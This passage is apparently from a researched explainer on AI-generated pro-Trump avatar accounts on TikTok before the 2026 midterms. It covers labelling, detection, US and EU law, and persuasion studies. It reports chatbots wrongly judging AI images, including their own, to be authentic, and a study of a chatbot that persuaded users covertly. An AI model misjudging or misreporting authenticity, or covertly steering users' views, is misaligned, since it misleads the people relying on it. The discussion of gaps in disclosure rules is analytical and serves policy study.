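Even if TikTok's total for labelled items is correct, it can't be used to tell whether the avatars' videos were labelled. If the 304 accounts had posted about 11,000 videos in all, that would be about one for every 270,000 items TikTok labelled, too few to noticeably change the total.

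Like TikTok's count of removed fake accounts, the total number of labelled videos leaves out whatever TikTok missed, so it doesn't show what share of AI videos have labels. That share can fall even as the total grows. If the number of labelled videos doubled while the number of AI videos tripled, the share would drop by a third.

The total also over-represents people with nothing to hide, because someone who makes cartoon cats has less reason to avoid the label than an operator posing as a Texan. Most AI-generated videos on TikTok could therefore be labelled while most of the deceptive avatars are not.

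### Could viewers have asked a chatbot?

A viewer who doubted that the woman at the racetrack was real could have shown a chatbot her picture, but the answer would probably have been unreliable. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes how the center's researchers used AI tools to create false evidence of election fraud, such as a person stuffing ballots into a drop box. They then asked chatbots whether the material was authentic. Most of the chatbots answered incorrectly, even when they had generated the images themselves.

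In an interview with Hendrix for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, called the chatbots "uniformly bad" at this. Some credited AI images to real photographers or linked them to real events.

In August, California began requiring AI companies to mark generated images. The researchers then tested the chatbots again, and they still failed. Most were not checking for the marks, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). Norden described Google's Gemini as an exception. It had started reading the metadata, which improved its results, and it reported its findings to users without claiming certainty.

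The Brennan Center's images showed supposed evidence of fraud, so its results only roughly indicate how a chatbot would judge a video of a woman praising Trump. A chatbot might be even less likely to flag that video as AI-generated, since nothing in it is implausible.

AI companies' own detectors would also have been hard to use. In August, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 providers with the human rights organisation WITNESS. The providers included HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars. Seven appeared to have no public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from the company's own generator. A viewer who didn't know which company's tool had made an avatar would have had to try one detector after another, and each negative result could at best have ruled out one company.

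### Would a label have helped?

A label would probably have made viewers somewhat less trusting, but many might have reacted in much the same way. For *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw a post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label, and rated its main claim on a five-point scale.

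In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, this would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile. The label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

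*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested a case closer to the pro-Trump avatars. In one of its three experiments, 223 people in Britain watched a two-minute video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Some saw a real actor and others an AI-generated version of her. Of those who saw the AI version without a warning, 87.5% believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those warned that it was a deepfake.

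Some participants may not have believed the warning, but half of the 30 who saw it and agreed that the video was fake still relied on the video. The influencer and her confession were invented, so participants may have been answering as they would about a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. Their warning also appeared before the video and was much harder to miss than a small label on TikTok.

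Later experiments in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also suggest that people can doubt a video without disregarding it. Whether people received a warning accounted for about 18% of the otherwise unexplained variation in how fake they thought a video was, but only 6% in how reliable they found its information.

Labels seem to affect political persuasion even less, at least for written messages. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and others nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in each case. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made text seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy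 it described, but did not significantly change support for the policy.

The pro-Trump avatars rely more than these messages do on who is speaking. A label might therefore matter more for an avatar, since a woman who doesn't exist can't be a Trump voter or anyone's friend, while a policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it. But some of Emily Hart's paying fans supported her after guessing that she wasn't real, and viewers of the labelled YouTube pundits still left comments and questions.

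None of these experiments measured the illusion of consensus. A suitable test would show two groups the same videos of invented Trump supporters, with labels for only one group, then ask both what share of Americans support Trump. If labels worked, the group that saw them should give lower estimates.

Labelling only some AI posts could make the others more convincing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people to judge true and false news posts with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. Participants seemed to treat the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, when it only showed that the image was AI-generated.

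Someone who regularly sees AI labels on TikTok may come to expect them on AI-generated people, and may then assume the woman at the racetrack is a real Trump supporter because her video has no label.

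## Does US law cover an invented supporter?

Suppose an American with no ties to any campaign uses AI to create a fictional nurse and posts a TikTok video in which she says she backs Trump. Nobody pays for the video. TikTok's rules require a label, but federal law does not, and state election laws probably don't either. The table shows how changing one fact affects which rules apply.

| What changes | Main US rules | Must viewers learn that she is AI-generated? |
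|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Federal exemption for unpaid online activity | No |
| A campaign pays | Federal disclaimer rules, with a gap for influencers | No |
| A foreign national pays | Ban on foreign spending in elections | No, though the spending may be illegal |
| A real candidate appears | State deepfake laws | In some states, near an election |
| She advertises a product | Consumer protection law and New York's law on synthetic performers | Yes, if New York's law applies |
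| She gives a false voting date | Laws against deceiving voters | No, though the post may be illegal |

### The unpaid nurse

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces civil campaign finance law. Its guide *Internet communications and activity* (2006) says that unpaid individuals and groups may use the internet to influence a federal election "without restriction", even if a campaign knows about it. They don't have to register or report their spending. A group that spends more than $1,000 this way does not become a political committee, so the $481 to $1,443 that videos for 13 linked accounts might have cost would probably not make their operators one. The exemption can also cover one person's incorporated blog that earns much of its income from its online activities, so an account that makes money from its posts wouldn't necessarily lose the exemption.

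The FEC deliberately left most online communications unregulated, writing in *Internet Communications* (2006) that they "are, and will remain, free from campaign finance regulation". These rules date from the era of blogs, when one person could not easily appear on video as hundreds of different people.

There is also no federal rule on AI in political messages, as Dale Leal noted shortly before the election. In 2024 the FEC declined to write one, saying that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology people use. That ban covers falsely claiming to speak or raise money for a candidate or party, and the nurse speaks only for herself. It could apply if she collected donations "for Trump" and her maker kept them.

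California requires AI companies to mark generated images regardless of who is shown, so the rule could cover a picture of the nurse. But it applies to the company that supplies the generator and doesn't require the person who posts the picture to tell viewers anything.

### If a campaign pays

Under the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*, online political ads need a notice if someone has "placed or promoted" them "for a fee" on another person's website, app or advertising platform. If a Republican House candidate's campaign paid to promote the nurse's video, it would have to name itself as the payer in text visible for at least four seconds, but the notice would not have to mention AI.

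The campaign could probably avoid the notice by paying a contractor to run the nurse's account, because posting on TikTok is free. In December 2023 the FEC considered adding paid political influencers to its revised definitions but left them out, according to Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023). An avatar isn't a typical influencer, but the campaign would likewise be paying the person who runs the account.

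Two proposals address this gap. The Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asked the FEC to require disclaimers on paid influencers' posts. It defined influencers partly by their "significant number" of followers, so a hundred new avatar accounts with few followers each might not qualify, even though TikTok can show their videos to people who don't follow them. In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act* (2026), which would require disclaimers on certain communications that political committees pay for. The Senate had not voted on it by early August. At that time, *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* (Austin, 2026) reported that only California and Texas had disclosure rules for paid political creators.

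California's disclosure rule for paid political posts dates from 2023, but regulators needed a court order to enforce it, and getting one could take months. On 19 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1130 (Stan, *California will fine paid political posts $5,000*, 2026), which allows fines of up to $5,000 per violation (Political Wire, *Newsom Signs Influencer Disclosure Law*, 2026). The disclosure rule covers state and local campaigns, so it wouldn't help much with a House race. The FEC also exempts messages that are only about federal candidates from state disclaimer laws.

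The FEC could not have punished even a clear breach of the federal rules during the midterms, because it needs four commissioners to approve enforcement and had only two. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reported on 2 December that more than 300 cases were waiting, nearly a third of them close to the five-year time limit. A Senate committee had just advanced two nominees, who would restore the quorum if the full Senate confirmed them. The law stays in effect in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. An FEC with a quorum could therefore still pursue an offence from October 2026 if somebody could show who had paid.

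### If the money comes from abroad

Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money in connection with American elections, including state and local ones. It doesn't count permanent residents as foreign nationals.

In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban on foreign spending but read it as covering only spending that expressly supports or opposes a candidate, not spending on political issues in general. Trump was not a candidate in 2026, so a foreigner who paid for an invented nurse to say "I back Trump" might not have broken campaign finance law. Paying for her to say "Vote for Ken Paxton" probably would have broken it, because Paxton was the Republican Senate candidate in Texas.

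If a foreign government hired an American firm, the firm would generally have to register with the Justice Department under another law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, and label its political material. But someone like Emily Hart's creator, who worked for himself in India, has no foreign client to declare. *Paid, Hidden, and Legal*, from the commentator's newsletter Hacking, But Legal, examines covert sponsorship that falls between this law and the campaign finance rules. It notes that nearly all proposed solutions rely on disclosure. A hidden operator overseas could ignore a disclosure requirement.

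### If a real candidate appears

Most state deepfake laws would apply only if the video also showed a real politician. Many target content that shows candidates saying or doing things they did not, and apply during the last 60 to 120 days before an election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. A 120-day period before the November election would have begun on 6 July, after the Times published its findings.

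Legislators probably focus on candidates because the harm is easier to define. A candidate has a reputation to defend and can prove that he never gave a speech. The nurse's video damages nobody in particular, and her support for Trump isn't a factual claim that a court could test.

Even depictions of candidates can be hard to classify. Paxton's campaign released an AI-generated ad in which his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, seemed to rewrite the Book of Genesis. Dale Leal reported that Talarico had made the remarks in the ad, but not in that setting. A notice about AI appeared after 20 seconds.

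Courts have blocked some of these laws and left others in place. California's AB 2839 banned people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated election content. Federal judge John Mendez blocked it in October 2024 on free speech grounds and ruled against it again on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The lead plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, makes political parodies.

Kohls has had less success in Minnesota, which restricts political deepfakes before party conventions and during voting periods. He had posted a video, labeled as a parody, in which an AI-generated Kamala Harris said things she never said. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, a federal appeals court refused in February 2026 to block the law while the case continued. The court held that Kohls lacked standing, meaning that he had not shown the personal risk needed to sue. It did not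 decide whether the law violates free speech. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the court denied a rehearing and that the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X.

Minnesota's law is also a poor fit for the nurse. It applies when the person depicted has not consented, but the nurse is invented, so there is no real person who could have consented.

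### If she sells something

The nurse's creator would face stricter rules if the nurse advertised a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires influencers to disclose payments for endorsing products. A separate FTC rule from 2024 bans testimonials by people who don't exist. The nurse could break that rule by claiming that a cream healed her hands, but not by saying that she would vote for the president.

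Two FEC commissioners wanted paid political influencers to follow a disclosure rule like the FTC's, according to Tech Policy Press' *If 2024 is the Influencer Election, Where's the FEC?*. On paper, people therefore have more protection when an invented person sells them a product than when that person shares political opinions, though the article says the FTC had rarely enforced its rule. *Consumer Protection, Voter Deception*, a student law review article, criticises the split between the two agencies.

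The nurse almost exactly fits New York's legal definition of a "synthetic performer". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) explains that this is an AI-made figure who seems to be a human performer but is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural" performer. Advertisers must conspicuously disclose that such a performer is in their ad.

The law took effect on 9 June 2026, but Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) says it applies to businesses advertising property or services for a commercial purpose. It could cover an ad in which the nurse models a MAGA T-shirt, but it would not cover a video in which she only praises Trump. It is less clear whether it would cover that video if her bio linked to a T-shirt shop. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer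 disclosure law* says the state attorney general would probably have to enforce the law, since it doesn't expressly let private people sue.

The federal government may try to override state laws like New York's. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Hilfer (2026) wrote in January, in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*, that the order made the future of New York's law unclear. But an executive order alone can't cancel a state law, and New York's took effect on schedule.

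### If she gives the wrong voting date

Suppose the nurse told Democrats to vote on Wednesday 4 November, the day after the election. Many states ban people from deliberately misleading voters about when or how to vote, and these laws are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than those on deepfakes. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that states may prohibit such messages.

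Federal law is less certain. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey over posts telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. An appeals court threw out the conviction in July 2025 because the law prosecutors used requires a conspiracy, and they had not proved that he joined one. That law might not apply to someone working alone. The fact that the nurse was artificial would make little difference in any of these cases, because a real nurse who knowingly gave the same false date could be just as guilty.

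### Could anyone sue TikTok?

A platform is usually not liable for the video itself. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, online services are not treated as the publisher or speaker of what their users post. The law also protects them when they remove posts in good faith, so TikTok could delete the nurse video or leave it up with little legal risk. Section 230 has exceptions, including for federal criminal law, and its protection is less certain if the platform's own AI tool generated the video.

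Section 230 has also limited what states can demand of platforms. California's AB 2655 would have required them to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near an election. Judge Mendez struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). X made a similar argument against Minnesota's law, but a judge ruled in December 2025 that the company lacked standing because the state had not yet tried to enforce the law, according to FindLaw.

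### Does the First Amendment protect her maker?

The person who writes the invented nurse's lines has free speech rights, although the nurse herself has none. A law requiring that person to label her as AI-generated would have to respect those rights.

Two Supreme Court decisions favour people who create invented supporters. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against lying about military honours, in the case of a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. After that ruling, the government can't easily punish someone for inventing a soldier who likes Trump.

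Supporters of labels have a good answer to the first case. An "AI-generated" label would leave the video's maker anonymous, whereas Ohio had demanded the leafleteer's name. The leafleteer also spoke as one person. Someone who runs a hundred invented nurses does much more than leave out a name, because they mislead people about how many supporters are speaking.

*Alvarez* is a harder obstacle to overcome. The main opinion left room to punish lies told to obtain money, which would help against a romance scammer but not against someone who only wants to influence voters. Courts have long upheld disclaimers showing who paid for a political ad, but an AI label shows how a video was made.

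An AI disclaimer can also change how voters receive the message. In an August interview, *California's Top Politics Watchdog on AI and Influencers* (Greenwood, 2026), Adam Silver, who chairs the state's campaign finance regulator, cited research in which disclaimers affected how some voters interpreted ads. He said the disclaimer was becoming "an intermediary between the recipient and the speaker", but he still thought campaigns should disclose AI when they use it to deceive the public.

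The size of the label matters too. In 2024, Mendez objected to AB 2839 partly because its disclaimer could fill the whole screen of a parody video. A short label on realistic invented people would be easier to defend, but the California and Minnesota cases were about real politicians and don't settle whether courts would uphold it.

A creator abroad has a much weaker claim to First Amendment protection. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. Emily Hart's creator was in India, so he could not have relied on the First Amendment himself, though his American followers might have argued that they had a right to hear from him.

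### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering the nurse. Under Article 50, people who use AI professionally to make a "deep fake" must tell viewers that the content is artificial. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

The Act defines a deep fake as something that resembles "existing persons", which seems to leave out an invented nurse. But in guidelines dated July 2026, the European Commission (2026) read "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and specifically mentioned realistic AI-generated avatars and personas. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the word more narrowly.

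Someone who runs the nurse as an unpaid hobby might not have to label her even under the broad reading, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. The Commission's examples of this use include individuals who share deep fakes on social media in a personal capacity. The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity, so someone with Emily Hart's business model would have to label the nurse.

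The rule can also apply to makers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see the content. The Commission gives posting on the "globally accessible internet" as an example, so the duty could in theory cover a video made in India for an audience in Texas.

Viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools. Companies that supply AI generators must also add machine-readable marks, though generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The EU postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

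Other countries are moving in a similar direction. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) examined 409 laws and policies from around the world, excluding US state laws. It found that measures introduced since 2023 have focused less on whether individual claims are true and more on platforms, victims' remedies and where content comes from. Rules about origin fit the nurse's case better than rules about truth, but national authorities and the EU's AI Office still have to find whoever made her before they can enforce the labelling duty.

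## Did the accounts change what voters thought?

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured whether the AI-generated Trump supporters changed anyone's opinion or vote. Four things normally have to happen for a video to change a vote, and there is no evidence for two of them.

| What has to happen | Evidence about the 304 accounts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A voter sees the video | Some posts had more than 500,000 views | How many of the viewers were real people who could vote in the US |
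| The voter believes the person is real | Comments under the posts | A survey of viewers |
| The voter's opinion changes | None | Opinions before and after, with a comparison group |
| The voter votes differently | None | Voting records or reported votes, with a comparison group |

Videos with many views can change very few votes, because only some of the people who watch them are persuaded, and only some of those vote differently. As an invented example, suppose the videos reached a million American voters and half of them took the avatars for real people. If 2% of that half came to like Trump more, and a tenth of those voted differently as a result, the videos would have changed 1,000 votes.

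### Did viewers take the avatars for real people?

Researchers told the Times that the comments suggested many users believed the influencers were real, according to The Star. But comments are a poor guide to what viewers in general believed, because most people who watch a video never comment, and someone who spots a fake may just scroll on. Some comments may have come from bots. A real person who thanked the woman at the racetrack may have guessed that she was artificial and not minded, like some of Emily Hart's paying fans.

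A message can persuade people even if they don't think a human wrote it. The labels tested in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* changed what people believed about the author but not how much the message influenced their opinions. Without a label, only 39% thought a human had written the message, while 31% thought it was AI-generated and the rest were unsure.

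The Decoder reports that AI-made fake videos and messages spread in Japan around its recent lower house election, and that 51.5% of respondents to a survey by Shinichi Yamaguchi, a professor at the International University of Japan, believed such fake news. The article does not give the survey question or the sample size, and the meaning of the figure depends on both. If Yamaguchi surveyed 1,000 people about a false story and counted all of them, 515 believed it. If he counted only those who had already come across the story, and there were 200 of them, 103 believed it, or about 10% of everyone surveyed.

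Believing a false story is also different from believing that an invented speaker is real, so the Japanese figure can't be used to estimate how many Americans the avatars fooled.

### Could hundreds of avatars create an illusion of consensus?

The avatars would work the way Andrew Yoon of CivAI suggested only if they made viewers overestimate how many people support Trump and if that mistake then affected what the viewers thought or did.

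Some experimental evidence suggests that repeated messages can make an opinion look more popular. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, researchers showed people several posts making the same false claim. When AI had reworded each post, participants rated agreement with the claim 1.7 points higher than a control group (confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). Identical posts raised the rating by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of post was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that rewording matters.

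The three "made a friend" videos fall between these conditions because different women say the same words. Like new wording, new faces might make copies look independent, but the experiment did not test this.

It is less certain whether a false impression of agreement changes opinions. In *Science by social media*, a representative sample of Americans read a blog post that either accepted or rejected human-caused climate change, followed by ten comments from ten invented people, all on the same side. The researchers concluded that readers' attitudes depended partly on how much agreement they perceived. But they randomly assigned the comments, not readers' perceptions, so something else about the readers could explain part of that link.

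In another experiment, researchers promoted opinions without telling participants where the opinions came from. When they promoted the second most popular opinion, it overtook the most popular one in 70% of cases, according to *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information* (2025). Participants were easier to influence when the material was complex and they felt less sure of their choice.

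Few Americans are unsure what they think of Trump, so these experiments probably overstate how much avatars could change opinions of him. Their estimates may be more accurate for subjects that viewers know little about, such as the corruption claims against Gavin Newsom.

Evidence from fake accounts active on social media is harder to interpret. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* compared people who had interacted with bots about Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, with similar people who had not. Contact with bots affected the tone of posts by the movement's supporters and by neutral users, but not by its opponents. The largest negative shift was in neutral users' posts. This suggests that fake accounts can influence people who haven't taken a side, but a person can write more negatively about a protest without changing their mind about it. The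 bots may also have targeted people whose posts were already changing.

Even if the accounts made Trump seem more popular than he is, that wouldn't necessarily help Republicans. A Trump supporter who thinks most people agree with her might be keener to vote, or she might decide that her side can win without her.

### Can AI "meaningfully shift voter opinion"?

The Times stated, without naming a study, that AI can change what voters think. Good evidence supports this for conversations with chatbots, at least when researchers pay people to have them.

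*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study led by Kobi Hackenburg that later appeared in *Science*, measured how far people agreed with political statements before and after talking to a chatbot that tried to persuade them. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted their views by 2.9 percentage points more than a fixed AI-written message did, a 41% larger effect. These figures imply a shift of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

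The fixed message is the better comparison for a TikTok video, which can't answer a viewer's objections. Fixed AI-written messages also changed attitudes in three experiments with 4,829 people, even on divisive policies such as an assault weapons ban (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This is a reason to doubt that small changes to an avatar's hair or eyes would matter much.

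In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that people received the message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions of the chatbot. For eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, when a natural opportunity arose. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

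| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Where this moves someone from the middle of the group | About the 51st percentile | About the 64th percentile |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change was small enough to be due to chance. It was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to raise it more often.

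TikTok doesn't have this limitation, since it can show people political videos they haven't asked for. But Velez and colleagues estimated that even people who received the hidden arguments moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. The third of users with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

One possible reason is that the hidden arguments were brief. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation when the argument was hidden, compared with 212 when it was open. "If you support Trump, you just made a friend" is nine words long and contains no argument.

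Experiments in which people talked with chatbots are a doubtful guide to how the avatars affected voters. Participants read several minutes of arguments, often on subjects they hadn't thought much about, and the chatbot could respond to whatever they said. Most of the pro-Trump videos that reporters quoted just pair a slogan with an attractive face. The chatbots also usually argued against people's existing views, whereas the avatars mostly addressed people who already liked Trump.

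### What have experiments with short videos found?

Some experiments have tested short videos by real people, with less discouraging results for would-be persuaders. For *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited more than 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. The feeds contained real TikTok videos. Some feeds included clips from influencers who praised China, some included Chinese state media, and others had only non-political clips. Most participants could skip any video, as on TikTok.

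Among people who could skip videos, the influencers raised favourability towards China by 0.21 on a four-point scale, while state media lowered it by 0.09. On average, people watched 28% of each influencer video, compared with 20% of each clip from popular entertainment accounts.

The difference between the influencers and state media suggests that an operator could gain by hiding who is behind a message. But the influencers mostly showed off trains, cars and modern cities, while state media often criticised the United States. Incerti and colleagues caution that they could not separate the effect of who delivered a message from the effect of its content.

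Their results may not apply to Trump, because most Americans know much less about Chinese cities than about him. The researchers measured opinions immediately after people watched the videos, so the effect may have faded. The videos also made no difference to whether people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government.

In a longer study, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the last presidential election. They encouraged some participants to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. To get them to watch, the researchers offered some of this group $20 every two weeks for correctly answering a quiz about the creators. Those offered the money watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

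The videos moved political attitudes by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. People assigned to openly political creators were several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris than the comparison group, which followed non-political creators. Part of that difference arose because the comparison group moved to the right. None of the creators significantly affected whether people voted.

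People seem to have been persuaded more by creators they trusted. Chmel and colleagues found the largest effects among people who felt most connected to their creators. Creators who seldom mentioned politics probably also had more influence per political video than those who discussed it constantly. An operator who spent months building a believable character might therefore persuade more people than one who posted slogans every day.

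Few of the pro-Trump avatars seem to have had that kind of relationship with viewers. Followers of the account whose avatar changed six times would have struggled to get to know the character. Jessica Foster and Emily Hart were more consistent characters, but their operators used followers' attachment to sell pictures.

There is less evidence on videos of artificial people. The AI-generated vegan influencer in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment changed what viewers thought about her, but she wasn't asking them to support a politician. A similar study of the pro-Trump accounts would need to measure opinions of Trump.

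### Why do sceptics expect little effect?

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 paper by Simon and Altay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on elections. Simon and Altay wrote it after the disasters that many had predicted for the 2024 elections failed to happen, and before the pro-Trump avatars appeared.

One argument against a large effect is that mass persuasion is difficult with any technology. A review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effects.

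People's attention is also limited. An operator can make a thousand videos cheaply, but each one competes with music, jokes and hundreds of other political posts. *Don't Panic (Yet)* also argues that demand matters more than supply, because people look for material that fits what they already believe. The internet already had plenty of misleading political posts before AI made them cheaper to produce.

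The pro-Trump avatars' scripts often addressed Trump supporters directly, and TikTok recommends videos that match a user's interests, so most viewers probably already agreed with the avatars. Repetition may even have made Trump's opponents more skeptical. In one experiment that Simon and Altay cite, repeated exposure to Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

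The argument about trust is less convincing for AI influencers. Simon and Altay expect people to ignore AI material from unknown sources because people rely on a few sources they trust, and they argue that AI can do little to make a source look trustworthy. But an avatar is designed to win trust by looking like an ordinary person, which a fake news article can't do. The 2024 experiment with real creators also suggests that people can come to trust somebody new within a few months.

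Weak results from advertising do not show that videos with no apparent sponsor will fail. The two experiments with real influencers found larger effects, but under conditions that the avatars seldom met. Overall, the evidence still favours the sceptics on the narrow question of whether these accounts persuaded many people to support Trump.

### Could they have had other effects?

A video can still move viewers who already agree with it to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 adults in the UK. After talking with an AI model for about seven minutes, people were more likely to sign a real petition with their own name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

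The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased signing mostly among people who already did. This finding is exploratory and needs confirmation. If it holds, experiments that measure only opinions could miss the effect that matters most for an audience that already supports Trump.

Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, though, and the experiments with short videos found no increase in either. The scripts that the Times and AFP quoted contain requests for comments and follows but no appeals to vote, which suggests that any effect on turnout would have been accidental.

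People who learn that hundreds of Trump supporters on TikTok were fake may also start to doubt the real ones. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* notes that people may reject accounts with opposing political views by calling them bots. Democrats could now dismiss real Trump supporters this way, and Republicans could do the same to his real critics. News reports about the avatars may have added to this distrust by reaching people who had never seen the videos.

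Some followers also lost money, whether or not the accounts changed any votes. The men who tipped Jessica Foster or subscribed to Emily Hart's page paid for a relationship with someone who didn't exist. The accounts that looked like romance scams could have caused larger losses, although the Times did not report any victims.

### What does the election result show?

Republicans lost both the House and the Senate on 3 November, but that result doesn't show whether the avatars affected the vote. They might have won Republicans some votes, lost them some by annoying people, or made no difference.

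A Republican victory would have been no better evidence of the accounts' effect. Millions of people voted for reasons that had nothing to do with TikTok, and nobody can observe the same election without the avatars. The possible effect is also tiny compared with everything else that influences an election. If the 1,000 changed votes in the earlier illustration had been spread evenly over the 435 House districts, each district would have had about two.

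Researchers have only begun to assess AI's part in the midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises a meeting of experts held days before the vote. Much of the meeting was about election officials, who worry that AI-generated content could undermine public trust in elections, and about how accurately chatbots answer voters' questions. The paper cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, while Incerti and colleagues cite a figure of 17% who regularly get news on TikTok. Chatbots may therefore be more persuasive per person than videos but reach fewer people.

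The evidence on earlier elections was thin too. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that the alarm about AI before the 2024 election rested on very little evidence, and that researchers still knew little about its actual impact.

To find out whether the avatars changed voters' opinions, researchers would need to decide at random who saw the videos. TikTok showed the videos to people whose behaviour suggested they would like them, so those viewers were probably more pro-Trump to begin with. Even with TikTok's records, comparing them with people who didn't see the videos would not show whether the videos changed their opinions.

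Researchers could test this on a copy of TikTok, as Incerti and colleagues did. Some participants would see the pro-Trump avatars in their feeds, some would see real people reading the same scripts, and others would see no political videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) already uses 30- to 60-second videos of human advocates, which researchers could remake with avatars. Afterwards, they would ask participants whether the people in the videos were real, what share of Americans support Trump, and what they think of him. This would test each part of Yoon's explanation separately.

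Alternatively, when TikTok finds a new group of such accounts, it could hide them from a random half of users immediately and from the other half a few weeks later, then survey both groups. This experiment would measure the effect of the real videos at the rate people normally see them. But TikTok would have to knowingly leave fake accounts up, which would be hard to defend just before an election.

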